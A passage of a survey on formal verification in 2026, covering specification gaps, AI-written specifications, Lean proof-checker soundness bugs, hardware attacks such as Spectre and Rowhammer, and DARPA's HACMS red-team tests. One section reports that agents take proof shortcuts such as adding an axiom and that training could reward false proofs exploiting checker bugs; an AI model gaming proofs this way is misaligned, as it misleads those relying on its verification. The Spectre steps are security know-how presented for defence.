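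Engineers must also be able to take over. In manual mode the controller should send no commands, or it might close a breaker that somebody is repairing. But a person can close both breakers by hand and then switch back to automatic, which breaks the original rule before the controller can act. A repaired specification has these assumptions:

- at most one of the two sensors on each breaker is wrong at any time;
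- in automatic mode, a breaker closes only when the controller tells it to;
- manual mode lasts at least one second, so that no breaker is still obeying an old command when it ends.

A breaker "works" if it moves within 0.1 seconds of a command. The guarantees are:

1. In automatic mode, the breakers never go from "not both closed" to "both closed".
2. If both are closed when automatic mode begins and B works, the controller opens B within one second.
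3. If the controller has been in automatic mode with working breakers and sensors for the last 10 seconds, and throughout that time the grid was dead and the generator ready, B is closed. The same holds for A after 60 seconds with a healthy grid.
4. The alarm sounds if a breaker's sensors have disagreed for one second, or if a breaker has failed to obey a command for one second.
5. In manual mode, the controller sends no commands.

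The specification still has a gap, because an alarm that never stops would satisfy guarantee 4, and operators would soon ignore it. One short rule has become five guarantees and three assumptions, and nearly every revision required knowledge of breakers or the people who work on them.

### Whether specifications are now the bottleneck

Tolmach and Klaus argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult work shifts to specifications and formal models. Before anyone can prove that a queue shared by several threads is correct, for example, someone has to decide whether it must preserve order and whether memory can run out. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes experience at their company that is consistent with this argument. AI systems proved two theorems about cryptographic code, while people designed the specifications,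 found loop invariants and chose axioms. Two theorems are weak evidence. Agents have since found the invariants for whole libraries, but the point about specifications has held up better.

In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) worries about how proofs are reviewed, because few people can check the definitions behind them, whereas anyone can check a bug report. When a proof took years, researchers staked their reputations on it and their peers examined it closely. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by a thousand, which is more than that kind of review can handle. He wants people to say which properties of software are verified instead of calling the software itself verified. He also doubts that all software has a precise notion of correctness. He compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat, which has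 no formula for correctness. In a substation, the breaker logic would correspond to the engine and the operator's display to the seat.

One reply is that many useful properties are generic, like the crash freedom proved for the 123 libraries. This is a good reason to prove crash freedom widely, but it doesn't help with the breakers, because a controller can be free of crashes and still do nothing.

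Another reply is that specifications are short, which is true relative to proofs but less so relative to code. For both Signal and xv6, the text that people had to trust was less than 2% of the proof's length. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) describes an AI-written proof in mathematics where putting the statements in separate files cut the text to audit by a factor of 379, although a person still had to judge whether the statement was the intended conjecture. But seL4's abstract specification is more than half as long as its C code, and the definitions behind xv6's final theorem are about 70% as long as xv6 itself.

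The most important reply is that AI can write the specification too. Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, is hopeful about this but sees a basic limit, because only the user knows what they meant. If someone asks a program to "remove duplicates" from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], the answer could be [1, 2, 3, 4] or [1, 3, 4], and even a better language model would need the user to specify which.

Even when the text is clear, the accuracy of specifications varies widely between models. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) had agents write specifications for 581 programming-contest problems and tested them partly with inputs that contestants had devised to break one another's programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 77.8% right, and two other frontier models got 51.1% and 57.8%. The failed specifications omitted assumptions about the input, accepted wrong outputs or rejected right ones. Writing the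 program was often easier. GPT-5.3 Codex could solve, in Python, 153 of 187 problems for which it had written a faulty specification.

*SpecGuardBench* (2026) tested newer agents, including Claude Opus 5, on turning written requirements into automatic checks. They succeeded on 45–63% of 291 tasks. By contrast, *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) found mistakes in 4 of Claude Opus 4.5's specifications for 110 small programs. The model repaired all four after the researchers added examples that the specifications should reject.

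In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), models were least accurate when they received an incorrect program along with the requirement. Only about a quarter of their specifications were correct. GPT-5.5 wrote many more specifications that the verification tool accepted than the other two models did, but its final score was only slightly higher. An agent that drafts a specification should probably not see the code.

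*SWE-Proof* (2026) found that agents that wrote their own specifications before fixing real software faults did no better than agents working without any. Correct specifications supplied by the researchers raised the agents' success rate by 8.6 to 11 percentage points. Models stronger than most of those in these studies now exist, so current accuracy is probably higher. Still, this evidence supports Tolmach and Klaus's view of where the difficulty now lies.

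Specifications are easier to write where careful written requirements already exist. Lahiri describes 3DGen, which translates published network standards into a language for describing message formats. A verified tool then turns each description into a provably correct, memory-safe parser. 3DGen has produced parsers for 20 formats. For infrastructure, this suggests starting with the code that reads standard control messages.

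### Testing and attacking a specification

The simplest check is to have a tool try to prove that the assumptions contradict each other, so that no input meets them, or that every output meets the postcondition. The first would have exposed the flaw in the SLTI theorem. Wang and colleagues ran such checks on 7,081 specifications that Verus had accepted together with their programs. Only 104 had either flaw, so most mistakes are subtler.

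Examples catch more, provided some of them describe behaviour the specification should reject. For the pumping station, an engineer could write down a day on which the grid fails at noon and neither breaker moves again. The rule "never both closed" accepts that day, which reveals the omission without a proof. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, examples exposed faults in 23.6% of the accepted specifications, but only 63.2% of those that passed every example were proved equivalent to the reference specification. Some of the rest may be fine, because a failed proof attempt does not establish a difference and some references may themselves be wrong. Reviewers found likely defects in 36 of the 61 references that looked suspicious. Planting bugs in the program, as the Python and Signal projects did, also tests whether a specification can reject something.

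Users can help even if they cannot read formal logic. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped develop, generates several candidate programs, finds inputs on which their outputs differ and has the user choose the correct one. In a small study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%. In *claimcheck*, Amster (2026) has one language model translate the specification back into English without seeing the original requirement, and a second model compare the two texts. A power engineer could also read the translation, and should not leave the comparison entirely to a model. When Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3 Codex judge its own faulty specifications, it accepted 49 of 191.

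Agents can also test specifications by trying to prove them false. In *Vero*, the benchmark of whole software repositories, agents found 38 confirmed defects in 9 of 43 projects. They proved that the reference program violated a specification, that no program could meet it, or that it contradicted another specification. For example, several specifications failed to require that two bit strings have the same length.

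Another approach is to write the specification several times and compare the versions, but language models often repeat one another's mistakes. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, sampled 30 specifications of one task from a model. Eight shared a mistake and only five were correct, so a vote would have chosen the mistaken version. The researchers instead build two small formal languages for each task, with no word-for-word translation between them. The model writes the specification once in each, and the system accepts it only if a solver proves the two equivalent. Compared with the best alternative, this raised the proportion of accepted specifications that were correct by 12.0% on one benchmark and 42.9% on a harder one.

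It cannot remove every shared misunderstanding. If the written requirement for the pumping station doesn't mention manual mode, both versions will omit it. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), a project in which agents built verified checking tools, found that independent reviewers with concrete counterexamples caught specification mistakes that the agents' own tests had missed. For the breakers, at least one reviewer should be someone who has operated them.

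### Proofs about the physical world

Fedorin (2026), in *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language*, points out that whether a specification suits its purpose usually depends on the world outside the program, so better programming languages can provide only limited help. Dickson made a stronger version of this argument against Tegmark and Omohundro in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that proofs are about systems of symbols, and that nobody has an exact formal model of the physical systems that matter most.

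Dickson's main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers verified that the landing software would not fail because of its own bugs, but they did not prove that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to about 40%. Dickson also asks how a buyer could know that a machine matches the one described in the proof, since it may have a manufacturing defect or a hidden backdoor.

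Omohundro replied that engineers should design systems so that their safety can be proved, instead of trying to verify whatever already exists. He added that physicists have complete laws for everyday phenomena and that each branch of engineering has its own formal models and design rules. The laws of physics are of little help with the pumping station, because manufacturers measure a breaker's opening time rather than calculate it from particle physics, and wear can change it. The advice about design is much more useful, because a metal bar that stops B from closing while A is closed would keep the two supplies apart even if the software and all the sensors failed.

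The two sides disagree less about infrastructure than about AI safety in general. Dickson's strongest objections concern proofs that a DNA sequence is harmless or that a chatbot will not misinform anyone. A commenter on his essay objected that the proposals asked for narrower things, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. In the same exchange, Omohundro said he aimed to protect infrastructure against AI attacks, using designs that a specified class of adversaries provably cannot break. Dickson accepts that verifying code is worthwhile for power plants and water treatment. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* likewise thinks proofs about biology are far out of reach, but broadly favours using AI to build verified software.

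A utility can therefore prove the controller's logic correct under stated assumptions about the equipment and check those assumptions while the station runs. For example, the controller could time every movement of breaker A and trigger a maintenance alert before the time reaches 0.1 seconds.

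## Faults beneath the proof: lean-zip, the Lean checker and hardware

The pumping-station proof relies on the breakers moving as fast as the engineer assumed. Software proofs likewise rely on their trusted base, and researchers have found faults in the programs' runtime, the proof checker and the hardware.

### Fuzzing a verified compression library

lean-zip is a compression library that ten AI agents wrote in Lean and proved correct. Its main theorem is about a round trip:

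for every file *d* smaller than 1 GiB and every compression level, decompress(compress(*d*)) = *d*.

In a later version, on the Lean website in June 2026, the calling program chooses the size limit.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how the researcher Kiran Gopinathan had a Claude agent attack lean-zip in April 2026. He first removed the theorems and documentation, in case the agent gave up early on code it knew to be verified. Over about 19 hours, the agent ran 16 fuzzers for a total of 105,823,818 runs. It also wrote 48 malicious files modelled on known faults in zlib, the C library that lean-zip imitates. It found no memory fault in lean-zip's own code.

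The round-trip theorem provides only part of the protection, because it covers only files that lean-zip itself compressed, and an attacker can send the decompressor any bytes. Most of the protection probably comes from the Lean language, which, like Rust, normally stops a program from reading or writing outside an array.

The agent did find a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that manages memory for every Lean program. To create an array of *n* bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + *n* bytes and stored the sum in 64 bits. For *n* = 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wraps around to 23, so the runtime reserved only 23 bytes but allowed up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes to be read into them. This is the same mistake as in the substation parser, with larger numbers. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger it. Every version of Lean up to then had the fault.

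The other finding was a denial-of-service bug in the code that reads ZIP headers, which no proof covered. The code tried to allocate as much memory as the header specified without checking the figure, so a 156-byte file with a listed size of several exabytes crashed the program. The ordinary unzip tool first compares the listed size with the real size of the file.

### A false proof that two checkers accepted

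A soundness bug makes a proof checker accept a proof of a false statement. That one statement can then be used to prove any other. For example, if the checker accepts 0 = 1, multiplying both sides by `length` gives 0 = `length`. It follows that `length` is at most 64, so the checker will accept a proof that the faulty substation parser is safe.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, made with AI help, that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture states that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Lean accepted the proof, and so did nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust. Three days later Gopinathan reduced Kumar's proof to a short proof of a plain falsehood and reported a bug in Lean's proof checker.

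In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), de Moura explains what failed. Lean users can define new types of data, including types nested inside others, such as a tree that contains a list of smaller trees. For nested types, the proof checker builds an auxiliary type. This auxiliary type omitted any parameter of the definition that no data field mentioned, so the checker never examined that parameter. An invalid expression there could lead to a proof of any statement, even a false one. Lean's front end, which processes what users type, would have caught the expression, but a program running inside Lean can send definitions directly to the checker.

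Nanoda did check that spot, but it had an unrelated bug that made it accept this expression. Its developer had fixed the bug a week before Gopinathan's report, and the Collatz proof passed only on the older version. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he cannot rule out that the AI system had seen the nanoda bug report.

De Moura's team had a fix ready an hour after the report. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-72844* lists versions before 4.32.2 as affected. The mistake was in the checker's code, not in Lean's logic, so proofs that don't rely on the bug remain valid, but it is difficult to know which proofs those are. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, notes that the highest level of Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying security products, requires formal proofs. He recommends that organisations using Lean for security recheck their existing proofs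 on the repaired version.

More soundness bugs came to light that summer, mostly because people had begun using AI to look for them. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) credits Patrick Hulin and GPT-5.6 Sol with one. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported others, and The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) describes several fixes:

- The checker remembered which expressions it had found equal. If it had matched *a* with *b* and *b* with *c*, it treated *a* and *c* as equal too, even where its own direct comparison would have failed. Its answers therefore depended on the order of the questions, and an OpenAI agent built two false proofs from this.
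- On a computer with at least 18 GB of free memory, a 32-bit counter in the runtime could overflow. The checker would then use memory that the runtime had already released, which an attacker could extend into a false proof.
- A test for whether an expression is a logical statement gave the wrong answer in rare cases. Nanoda accepted the resulting false proof as well.

### How much a second checker helps

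Lawrence Paulson, the original developer of Isabelle, is sceptical of independent checkers. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he writes that he knows of no case in which one caught an error that the main checker had missed. Two days later, de Moura's postmortem reported several such cases, as nanoda had caught all the additional programming mistakes that OpenAI's system had found by then. Nanoda still missed the Collatz proof and one of the August exploits, so a second checker helps a good deal but does not catch every error.

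Paulson's criticism of the checker's size seems stronger. Lean and Rocq build nested types and recursive functions into their checkers. Isabelle constructs them from a few basic principles outside the checker, so a mistake in the construction cannot create a contradiction. This is much more work for the developers, and Paulson acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too.

Lean's developers chose to verify a checker. In October 2026, de Moura announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean would come with four additional checkers. Under the close supervision of the Lean developer Joachim Breitner, Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, and a proof that it accepts only consistent sets of definitions and theorems. The proof assumes that a form of set theory is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent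 logic as strong as Lean's cannot prove its own consistency.

Lean's official checker verified the proof about con-leche. A bug in that checker could in principle undermine the result, but only if Claude's proof happened to exploit it. De Moura considers Lean's compiler and runtime more likely to contain a remaining fault. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into Rust and then proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. For both checkers to accept an invalid proof because of such a fault, it would have to affect the compilers or runtimes of both languages.

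### Why AI-written proofs need more checks

A person who makes an honest mistake is very unlikely to hit an obscure bug in the proof checker. But a language model in training may get the same reward for a false proof that the checker accepts as for a real one, so training could favour whichever is easier to find. As of December 2026, exploiting checker bugs remains a theoretical worry. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports not yet having seen an agent do it without an explicit request. Agents do take simpler shortcuts, such as adding an axiom, as one did during the xv6 project. For a company buying verified software, the easy checks for added axioms and altered theorems are probably the most useful.

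The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious. It recommends checks of increasing strength:

- **Listing the axioms.** One command prints every axiom a theorem depends on, including those used by earlier results. Lean has three standard ones. An unfinished proof appears in the list as an additional axiom.
- **Comparing the theorem with a trusted statement.** A person writes the intended theorem in a separate file. A tool called comparator then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, checks it again outside, and confirms that it proves exactly that theorem.
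- **Using several checkers.** Comparator originally ran only Lean's own checker, so the Collatz bug could defeat it, as The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledges. The public comparator website now runs nanoda by default.

The editor's tick marks are much weaker evidence. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a nonsensical proof that the editor ticked because of a fault in a function for cutting pieces out of text. The proof checker itself had no soundness bug.

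Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, suggests four questions about any AI-generated Lean proof in Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean's official checker?

Of 290 results that OpenAI published with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. Compiling a proof can be difficult. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory compiling Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and he needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory. He also used a sandbox, because compiling a Lean project can run any code its writer included.

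Running more checkers does not catch a misstated theorem. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately misstated Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Lean's subtraction on natural numbers gives 0 whenever the true answer would be negative. So if a statement requires primes *p* and *q* with (*p* + *q*) − *n* = 0, the primes 3 and 3 work for *n* = 20, because Lean evaluates 6 − 20 as 0. All six checkers correctly accepted the proof, because the statement as written is true.

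*The Footprint Moved*, from the AI-written website Artificial Wasteland, gives a rough idea of which problems are common. The site used Buzzard's questions to check its own 26 Lean files. Six checkers accepted all of them, but two files no longer compiled with the newest Lean, and thirteen statements on the site went beyond what the files proved. Eight theorems depended on more axioms than before, although nobody had edited the files, because a new Lean release proved the same results by a different route. A supplier should therefore give the exact version of the proof assistant with every proof.

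These checks are feasible even for very large proofs. An AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, and that day Sutherland (2026) reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 of the proof's files compiled. The five main theorems used only the standard axioms and matched the trusted statements, and nanoda checked the whole proof in less than half an hour. But de Moura warns that the current method of running external checkers will not scale to the largest projects, some of which already exceed 50 million lines.

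### Verified distributed systems and the libcrux dispute

Faults outside the proved code also occur with tools other than Lean. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified distributed systems in which several computers cooperate even if some fail. The researchers found 16 bugs, including some that crashed servers or returned wrong results, but none in the protocols that the proofs covered. Most were in the thin layer of code connecting the verified part to the operating system and network. One server could not recover if a crash had left its log half-written. Another fault was in a verification tool, which could report success when the solver it relied on had crashed.

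Csmith had found a similar pattern in CompCert. The faults Fonseca and colleagues found came from a small part of the trusted base, so testers know where to look first.

In 2026 a dispute broke out over libcrux, a cryptographic library from CE Labs, also known as Cryspen. The cryptography consultancy Symbolic Software objected in *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) to marketing that promised "the highest level of assurance", and reported several faults. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-76234* (2026) lists some of the bugs CE Labs later fixed in libcrux. One part of the library did not properly check the length and format of secret keys, and another crashed instead of returning an error.

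Cryspen replied in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that verified libraries can still have bugs and need testing and manual review as much as any others. In its experience over a decade, bugs had appeared in unverified wrappers and platform-specific code but not in large verified components. According to Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), Cryspen also stated in the reply that "no bugs have been found in the verified code".

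A week after that reply, Symbolic Software (2026) reported a fault in the proofs themselves. The proofs covered a version of ML-DSA, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, that uses Intel's AVX2 instructions. They relied on axioms describing those instructions, and a mistake had made the axioms false. A false axiom is as damaging as a soundness bug because it can be used to prove anything. The code may still compute the right signatures, but the affected proofs are no evidence that it does. Symbolic Software also found two violations of the ML-DSA standard in executable code, including an ineffective check on the size of numbers in a signature. Cryspen fixed both in March.

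Cryspen's general observation fits what Fonseca and colleagues found, but the false axioms are a serious exception. Listing the axioms would not be enough to catch the false ones, since someone also has to compare each one with the processor's manual or test it on a real processor.

### Timing leaks and disturbed memory

Even an accurate copy of the manual would leave out some of what processors do. Most formal models describe how each instruction changes registers and memory, but not how long it takes or what it leaves in the cache, the small fast memory beside the processor. Spectre, a class of attack that researchers disclosed in January 2018, exploits what stays in the cache. Take this code, where `table` has 64 entries:

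```
if i < 64:
    x = table[i]
    y = other[x * 4096]
```

An attacker who can choose `i` proceeds as follows:

1. The attacker sends many valid values, so the processor comes to predict that the check will succeed.
2. The attacker sends a value of `i` so large that `table[i]` would be the location of a secret byte.
3. While it waits for the result of the check, the processor guesses that `i` is valid and runs the next two lines early. This loads an entry of `other` whose position depends on the secret.
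4. The check fails and the processor discards `x` and `y`, but the entry it loaded stays in the cache.
5. The attacker measures which entry of `other` now loads quickly, and so learns the secret byte.

A memory-safety proof for this code remains valid, because in the formal model the program never reads `table[i]` for an invalid `i`. Spectre is easiest to exploit when the attacker can run a program on the same processor, so a controller that runs only its owner's software is less exposed than a shared server. Attacks over a network are possible but slow. In 2018 Michael Schwarz and colleagues extracted about 15 bits an hour over a network, a rate at which a 256-bit key would take about 17 hours.

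To prove that there are no such leaks, researchers usually compare two runs that differ only in their secrets and show that an attacker would observe the same things in both. In proofs like HACL*'s, the attacker can observe only which instructions run and which addresses they access. For Spectre, the observations must also include the steps the processor takes on a wrong guess.

The hardware then has to leak no more than those observations. In 2023 Zilong Wang and colleagues used a tool called LeaVe to prove this for several small open-source RISC-V processors. Outsiders cannot do the same for most commercial processors because their designs are secret. The seL4 researchers have worked on an operating-system defence called time protection, in which the kernel gives programs separate parts of the shared cache and resets the processor's other internal state when it switches between them. In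 2023 Robert Sison and colleagues formalised in Isabelle what a kernel must do for this to work. Time protection also needs a processor that can reset all the relevant state.

Rowhammer undermines a more basic assumption, that memory keeps its contents until an instruction changes them. In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed that repeatedly reading the same rows of a memory chip can flip bits in neighbouring rows. The next year, Google researchers used this to let an ordinary program take control of a Linux computer, by changing the table that determines which memory the program may access. The program never wrote to that table, so a proof that it could not do so would have been correct but would not have prevented the attack. In the separation logic of the xv6 proof, this would amount to changing `count` without holding its token.

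Chip designers can prevent this by counting how often the processor opens each row and refreshing the neighbours in time. Suppose a row loses a bit after its neighbours have been opened *T* times in total. It has two neighbours, so if the chip refreshes it before either has been opened *T*/2 times, the total stays below *T*. The proof is valid, but *T* comes from measurements and falls as manufacturers make memory denser. It was about 139,000 in the 2014 experiments and around 10,000 on some chips by 2020. In 2021 Google researchers flipped bits two rows away, which a proof about immediate neighbours does not cover.

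## Installing verified software: the DARPA helicopter and later programmes

Hardly any operator can replace all its software with verified code, so it matters how well a small verified part can protect the rest. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, tested this from 2012 to 2017 in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. Engineers rebuilt existing vehicles in stages, and a "Red Team" of professional hackers attacked each version. The aircraft were a small open-source quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that flies itself but has room for two pilots.

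### The original aircraft and the first rebuild

HACMS assumed an attacker who knows everything about a vehicle, including its source code, but has no physical access to it. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards explain in *The HACMS program* (2017) that the programme concentrated on remote attacks because an attacker can use them on many vehicles at once.

At the start, the Red Team had six weeks with the vehicles, their documentation and their source code, and found serious vulnerabilities in all of them. It could connect to the quadcopter in flight, make it ignore its operator, crash the operator's computer and then take control of the aircraft. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by seL4's developers, reports that the team also compromised the helicopter enough that it could have crashed it or diverted it anywhere.

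In the first 18-month phase, researchers rewrote much of the quadcopter's flight-control and communication software in Ivory, a language from Galois that compiles to memory-safe C. The result had about 80,000 lines of what the programme called high-assurance code and nearly all the original functions. The researchers proved three properties of the whole system:

- it is memory-safe;
- it drops every message that is malformed or not authenticated;
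- the motor controller eventually acts on every well-formed, authenticated message that reaches the aircraft.

The last property rules out a quadcopter that ignores all messages, but it sets no deadline and does not cover jamming, which stops messages from reaching the aircraft. The Red Team again had six weeks and all the source code, but could not break in by radio.

### Confining the unverified software

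The next phase was more realistic, because it deliberately included software that nobody had verified. The helicopter has a flight computer, which keeps it in the air, and a mission computer, which talks to the ground station and tells the flight computer where to go. The mission computer originally ran one large program on Linux. Boeing's own engineers did most of the work of moving it to seL4. Slightly simplified, they took four steps:

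1. They ran the whole old system, including Linux, in a virtual machine (a software imitation of a computer) on top of seL4. This adds no security by itself, because an intruder still finds everything in one place.
2. They split the system into several virtual machines and allowed only the communication each one needed.
3. They rewrote the critical parts as small programs that run directly on seL4, without Linux.
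4. They analysed how much damage an attacker could do from each part.

The final arrangement looked roughly like this:

```
ground station -- network component -- mission manager -- flight computer

|
                                  Linux with camera software
```

The parts had very different levels of assurance. Only seL4, at about 10,000 lines of code, had a full proof of functional correctness. The mission manager, which also checked the encryption, was memory-safe because it was written in Ivory. The network component was ordinary C, but an attacker who took it over could only alter or inject packets, which the mission manager would reject. The engineers expected the Linux partition to have vulnerabilities. An attacker who took over that partition could not reach the flight computer but could send false data to the mission manager, which checked what it received.

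seL4's developers acknowledge that the argument connecting these pieces was informal. They also point out that the method works only for properties the architecture can enforce. It can keep camera software away from the flight controls, for example, but it cannot make the mission manager choose a sensible course.

### What the Red Team achieved, and what the tests left out

For the second test, the Red Team received administrator rights inside the Linux partition, as if it had already broken in. After six weeks it had not escaped the partition or broken into the aircraft from outside. In one test it attacked the quadcopter from within during a flight and destroyed the camera application, but the aircraft kept flying normally.

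In February 2017 the helicopter flew a mission near Mesa, Arizona, with a safety pilot on board. Malicious camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked the mission computer in flight. They compromised some subsystems, but the pilot never had to touch the controls.

Giving the attackers a foothold made the test much more informative, because it tested the partition directly, whether or not they could find a vulnerability in Linux. The test was still limited to one team working for six weeks. In 2021 DARPA also challenged hackers at the DEF CON convention to take over the quadcopter, and the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 is used across a wide range of sectors* reports that they failed.

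The tests excluded physical attacks, and the programme assumed that the hardware was correct. Radio jamming and many other aspects of communications security were also out of scope. Draper's *The Fracture Project* (2017), the final report of the laboratory that led the Red Team, credits the engineers with "an unprecedented level of security" against many important classes of attack. It also reports that vulnerabilities remained at the end:

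- Some specifications did not say what their writers meant. One aircraft could leave its permitted area despite a geofence, the software meant to keep it inside. A ground vehicle could be made to hit obstacles because the specification misjudged how fast it could brake.
- Communications were still vulnerable, as one would expect after the decision to exclude most of them.
- Engineers who were not experts sometimes believed that a tool guaranteed more than it did.

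Fisher and colleagues describe the helicopter's geofence as proved functionally correct. Draper doesn't say which aircraft escaped, but such a proof would not prevent an escape that the specification allowed. The Red Team also found a replay attack, in which an attacker records a genuine message and sends it again. Proving that messages are authentic may not rule this out, because the copy is still authentic, so the specification must also require each message to be new.

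### PROVERS: verification for ordinary engineers

HACMS relied heavily on researchers. Its successor, PROVERS, is a 42-month programme to make the tools usable by ordinary developers, according to DARPA's *Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems*. The upkeep of proofs is another concern, according to ASDNews' *BAE to Aid Secure DoD Software Development* (2024), which reports a $6 million PROVERS contract for the defence company BAE Systems.

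Collins Aerospace leads another PROVERS team. *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System* (Cofer, 2025) reports that the company's software for coordinating several drones ran unmodified in a virtual machine on seL4. The software completed a surveillance mission in a simulation that included a real computer board. This is the first step of the helicopter's retrofit. seL4 controls what enters and leaves the virtual machine, but an intruder inside it could still reach everything there. The software also needs several processor cores, which the team's seL4 setup did not yet support, so two of its applications ran outside seL4.

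In May 2026 the company presented an experiment with language models. Tahat, Hardin and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Natural Language Requirements to Verified Implementations for Model-Based Systems Engineering*, had a model read 37 pages of English requirements for an infant incubator and write a contract, consisting of a precondition and a postcondition, for each one. For example, "if the air is too cold, the heater shall be on" becomes

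assume: temperature < lower limit

guarantee: heater = on

Each contract cites the page it came from, so an engineer can compare the two. The model also writes the program. Conventional verification tools then check the program against the contracts and return any errors for the model to fix.

Without help, OpenAI's Codex read 19 million tokens in 33 minutes and did not finish even one block of contracts. The researchers then extracted general rules for translating typical sentences from a worked example and gave them to Codex. With these rules, it wrote more than 40 contracts in about 25 minutes and read 4.9 million tokens. In a second experiment, it repaired 17 errors in the program's data types and passed every check in under 20 minutes.

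These results are promising, but the incubator is a small example from a 2009 handbook, which the model may have seen in training. Tahat and colleagues label the demonstration without the rules as GPT-5.1 and the one with the rules as GPT-5.2, so the newer model may account for some of the improvement. The program was written in a subset of Scala, and support for Rust programs on seL4 was still to come.

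Lockheed Martin has tried something similar with the University of Manchester, combining Claude 3.5 Sonnet with an automatic verification tool and applying them to Lockheed's own specifications. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of that tool, describes this as useful evidence but calls for much more independent validation before anyone deploys the combination.

Little public data is available on the cost of adoption. The developers of seL4 wrote after HACMS that engineers could build such systems for less than the cost of traditional testing. DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Capstone* describes projects of about 24 months meant to measure the cost, time and expertise needed on military systems already in use. In smaller 18-month projects, a red team will attack each system before and after the work.

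Shull (2026), a US defence official, counts more than 20 earlier transfers of DARPA's tools to military procurement programmes. *Provable Security* also proposes a graded set of requirements that buyers could write into contracts. The supplier would first deliver an accurate description of the system's architecture, then a description of every valid input, then evidence of memory safety. Only the top two levels require proofs, first of chosen properties and then of security against a stated threat. A water company could use the same requirements, and even from the lower levels it would learn a good deal about equipment it now buys on trust.

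### The Nitro Isolation Engine

Verification has spread faster in large technology companies. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, runs virtual machines for many customers on each physical computer, and a program called a hypervisor keeps them apart. AWS's Nitro Hypervisor also contained drivers and business logic, which made it too complicated to verify as a whole, so engineers moved the isolation code into a small new component, the Nitro Isolation Engine. According to Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation*, the rest of the hypervisor has lost its privileges, much like the helicopter's camera software. It must now call the engine to perform any operation that touches a customer's virtual machine.

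Chong, Dockins and colleagues report about 330,000 lines of formal models and proofs in Isabelle. The proofs establish functional correctness, which here includes memory safety and that every verified operation finishes. They also show that one customer's virtual machine cannot alter another's private state, and that this state stays hidden except where the specification permits disclosure.

The specification covers even requests that make no sense, such as a virtual processor's request to switch itself on. The processor must already be on to make the request, so the engine has to return the error "already on" and change nothing else.

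AWS released the engine in June 2026 on all its machines with the new Graviton5 processor. InfoQ (2026) describes the result as "mathematically proven isolation between virtual machines", which is somewhat overstated. The proofs cover the main operations for creating, running and removing virtual machines, but not yet the management of PCI devices or the virtual interrupt controller. Saidi adds in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the proofs assume a correct Rust compiler and correct hardware. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the code and proofs.

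Amazon had advantages that a utility lacks. It designed the engine for verification from the start, wrote it in a restricted subset of Rust, and introduced it on new computers of its own design. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (Cook et al.) cites a survey of 32 deployed verified systems. The largest had at most hundreds of thousands of lines of code and took specialist teams several person-years.

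### Between a proof and a pumping station

The most obvious obstacle is how long industrial equipment stays in use. The US standards agency NIST puts the typical lifetime of industrial control components at 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office computers. If a utility replaces its controllers evenly over 15 years, it will have replaced only a third of them five years after a verified model goes on sale. Retrofitting old controllers is often impossible because seL4 needs a processor with memory protection, which many small controllers lack. Even on the quadcopter, the engineers had to replace the original chip before they could replace the software.

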